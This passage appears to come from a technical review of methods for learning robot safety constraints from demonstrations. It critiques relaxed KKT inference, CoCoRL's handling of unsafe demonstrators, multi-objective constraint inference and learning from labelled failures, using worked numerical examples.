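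The video-based method in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has this weakness too. It tracks a few points on each object and infers how far apart objects must stay and how they must be oriented. When a distance limit affects a demonstration, the learned limit equals the distance between the objects when the demonstration reaches that limit. If a person never brings a hammer within 30 centimetres of a vase, although 20 would be safe, the method can therefore learn a limit of 30.

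Qiu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in these limits. If the two position estimates from the cameras are each off by up to half a centimetre, the part of the bound that covers vision allows the squared distance to be off by $2(0.3)(0.01)+0.01^2=0.0061$ square metres, which is about 1 centimetre at a distance of 30 centimetres. Another part covers errors in the learned dynamics. But the bound compares the learned limit with the one the method would find with perfect vision and dynamics. That limit would still be 30 centimetres, so the bound doesn't cover the 10 centimetres of unnecessary distance.

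### Relaxing the KKT conditions

Human demonstrations rarely satisfy the KKT conditions exactly. For example, on the line from 0 to 10, with cost $(10-x)^2$ and a true limit of 6, one demonstration might stop at 6 and another at 5.8. The exact conditions then have no solution, because they require the limit to be at both points.

Chou and colleagues (2020) therefore still require every demonstration to be safe and every multiplier to be nonnegative, but turn the other two conditions into penalties. The program minimises

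$$\sum_j\Big(\|\text{stat}(\xi_j)\|_1+\|\text{comp}(\xi_j)\|_1\Big),$$

where "stat" is the imbalance between the forces in the stationarity condition and "comp" measures how far complementary slackness is from holding. On the line, the best answer is a limit of 6. The demonstration that stops there fits perfectly. For the other, the program balances the cost's slope with a multiplier of 8.4, and since the stop is 0.2 short of the limit, the penalty is $8.4\times0.2=1.68$.

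This is a sensible way to find one good estimate, but it's unclear how to certify states with it. The exact method considers every constraint with zero KKT violation. The relaxed method has to allow some violation, and if it allows too little, it may rule out the true constraint. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee is difficult because the relation between excess cost and KKT violation is generally unknown.

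Two demonstrators show how loose that relation is. One takes the long way around a building, doubling the cost, but no small change would improve the route, so the KKT violation is zero. The other moves along a straight line in steps of 10 centimetres, but their hand shakes 1 centimetre to either side. If the cost is the sum of squared step lengths, the shaking adds only 4%. Yet it produces an imbalance of 0.08 at each state, nearly as much as the 0.10 from a 30-degree turn around an obstacle.

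Large KKT violations can still be a useful warning. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* links its poor estimate for the BlockedAnt robot to larger violations in that robot's demonstrations. But small violations do not prove that a demonstration is good, as the route around the building shows.

### The robot bartender

The main evidence that the relaxed program works with human demonstrators is the robot bartender experiment, in which the KKT method labelled every state correctly from five demonstrations in virtual reality. Chou and colleagues assumed that the demonstrators were trying to minimise the sum of squared changes in the arm's joint angles. Three of the 15 unknown numbers described the bar top, two the cabinet, six the permitted tilt and rotation of the hand, and four the space to keep clear around the customer.

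Solving the relaxed program took 17.2 seconds. Checking whether a single state was safe took another 16.4 seconds on average, and finding a certified box took 12.1. A planner then used the certified boxes to find new safe movements.

The sampling method's accuracy sometimes dropped on the same recordings, even for the tilt limits, because it treated trajectories that scored better on the objective as unsafe when some of them were safe.

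Chou and colleagues conclude from this experiment that certificates from suboptimal demonstrations tend to be correct in practice. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one scene and five recordings, and the constraints all had the box shapes that the learner assumed. The demonstrators also seem to have come close to every limit, since the method could hardly have located them all otherwise. Over-cautious demonstrators might have produced a different result.

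### One unsafe driver in the convex hull

CoCoRL can learn from inefficient demonstrators, but they must be safe. Lindner and colleagues call this requirement a main limitation and leave unsafe demonstrations to future work. Their model of noisy, Boltzmann-rational demonstrators doesn't remove it, because in that model even demonstrators who make mistakes choose only among safe policies.

Adding a fourth driver to the earlier example shows how much one bad demonstration can harm the estimate. The original three drivers' shares of time spent speeding and driving too close were (0.1, 0) for A, (0.2, 0.1) for B and (0, 0.2) for C, and the true limit on each share was 0.2. The fourth driver, at (0.5, 0.1), speeds half the time, well above the 0.2 limit.

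| | Three safe drivers | With the fourth driver |
|---|---|---|
| Corners of the hull | A, B, C | A, C, fourth driver |
| Area of the hull | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| Share of the hull that is unsafe | 0% | 45% |
| Best policy for an impatient driver | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.1) |

The hull triples in size, and nearly half of it lies above the speed limit. A planner for an impatient driver, who likes both speeding and driving close, then chooses exactly what the unsafe driver did. Adding a thousand safe drivers wouldn't change this, because extra points never shrink a hull.

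No policy in the hull can exceed a limit by more than the worst demonstrator does, because its expected costs are weighted averages of the demonstrators' expected costs. If every driver exceeds the limits by at most 0.02, so does every policy in the hull.

Unsafe demonstrations affect other kinds of safe set to different degrees. On a grid, the learner wrongly certifies only cells that the demonstration visits. If the learner assumes that permitted tilts form a single interval, one careless tilt of 15 degrees leads it to certify every tilt up to 15 degrees, even if the true limit is 10.

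### Discarding and down-weighting demonstrations

Removing demonstrations doesn't make CoCoRL's hull unsafe, so bad ones can be discarded, but they are hard to recognise without knowing the constraint. An unusual driver may be dangerous, or may be the only one who shows how far it's safe to go. Removing the outermost demonstrations would discard the ones that make the hull useful.

The learner can still guarantee safety if it knows the maximum number of unsafe demonstrators, even without knowing which ones they are. For example, with four drivers and at most one unsafe, it can leave out each driver in turn, form the hull of the other three, and keep only the policies that lie in all four hulls. At least one of those hulls is formed only from safe drivers, so every remaining policy is safe.

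In this example, the only behaviour left is B's, at (0.2, 0.1). This estimate is correct but gives a planner no choice. With $d$ features and at most $m$ unsafe demonstrators, at least one point always remains if there are more than $m(d+1)$ demonstrators. With four features and at most five unsafe drivers, 26 drivers are enough. But checking every way to leave out five of 200 drivers would mean computing about 2.5 billion hulls.

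Giving suspicious demonstrations less weight doesn't change a hull, because each point is either included or not. It also fails in likelihood methods that assign zero probability to any trajectory through a forbidden state. If one recorded run enters such a state, the dataset has zero probability under the true constraint, however little weight that run has.

The learner could instead assume that the rule allows occasional violations. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) presents a method that learns a limit on an average cost, so a demonstration can satisfy the limit despite one costly moment. The method requires a known reward and can learn only one constraint. It can also learn to allow violations that were only careless. If demonstrators collide in one run out of 20 although collisions are strictly forbidden, a limit that fits their demonstrations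 allows the robot an average of 0.05 collisions per run. The paper suggests requiring future limits to hold with a stated probability, which would restrict individual runs more directly.

### Demonstrators with different rules or goals

A demonstrator who appears to violate a constraint may be following a different rule. For example, trained staff may be allowed to enter an area that visitors can't, and a learner that pools demonstrations from both groups will infer that anyone may enter.

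Liu and colleagues describe a method by Qiao and colleagues (2023) that separates such groups. It estimates how likely each group is to produce a given state and action, and assigns each trajectory to the group most likely to have produced it. For each group, it alternates between inferring a constraint and training a policy. Someone still has to decide which group's constraint the robot should follow. If one group is reckless, the method will infer a permissive constraint for it and won't flag that constraint as wrong.

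Behavior that looks inefficient may also reflect a different goal. If a learner assumes that every driver wants the shortest route, it may infer from a driver who takes a scenic route that the direct road is closed. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with MOCI, a method that assumes all experts obey the same constraint but have different preferences.

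In their gridworld, one type of expert prefers grass, another prefers rocks, and both must stay off water. The learner receives the experts' trajectories without labels. It estimates the probability that each type produced each trajectory, then updates each type's preferences. It also bans unvisited cells one at a time, using a greedy search like Scobee and Sastry's.

Shah and colleagues tested whether separating the types helps by comparing, across 50 sets of demonstrations, the full method with a version that assumes a single type.

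| Average result | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden cells found | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Cells marked forbidden that really were | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Safe cells marked forbidden | 2.2% | 2.1% |

These differences are small, given that the figures in the top two rows had standard deviations of 11 to 18 percentage points across runs. Shah and colleagues also report an error of 0.027 for MOCI, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. But the version with one type had an error of 0.0267, so separating the types probably explains little of that improvement.

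MOCI also marks some safe cells as forbidden because neither type of expert had a reason to go there, and it misses an average of 4.5% of the forbidden cells. Users have to choose the number of expert types in advance. The method offers no protection against violations in the demonstrations. It considers banning only cells that no expert visited, so if one expert steps on a water tile once, the learner can never forbid that tile.

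### Learning from labelled failures

Recorded failures can provide evidence of unsafe behaviour without a cost function, δ or any other assumption about how efficient the demonstrators were. Suppose someone ran the pump at speed 6 and recorded dangerous vibration. An unsafe band 2 units wide that contains 6 must lie between 4 and 8, so the learner can correctly certify speeds below 4 and above 8 as safe.

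Two recent methods learn policies from fixed recordings and use examples of undesirable behaviour to infer what to avoid. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses labels on whole trajectories, which don't show which steps were risky. It therefore applies multiple-instance learning, which learns about individual items from labels on groups, to predict whether each state-action pair is risky, and trains the policy to avoid pairs with a high predicted risk. *OSIL* (2026) trains a cost model to estimate how likely behaviour is to be undesirable, and uses it to set up a CMDP. Neither method needs rewards or costs for individual steps, and both papers report safer policies than earlier methods without a loss of reward.

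Both methods learn a cost function that may permit dangerous behaviour unlike any of the recorded failures, so neither guarantees a safe set. Both also depend on what people mean by "undesirable". If someone marks a run as undesirable because it was slow, and a learner with exact conditions takes this to mean that the run broke the safety rule, the run gets the same kind of false label that too small a δ produces.

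Collecting failures also requires someone or something to fail. That may be acceptable when accident records already exist or when the failures happen in a simulator. With a new physical robot, collecting failures brings back the risk that learning from safe demonstrations was meant to avoid.
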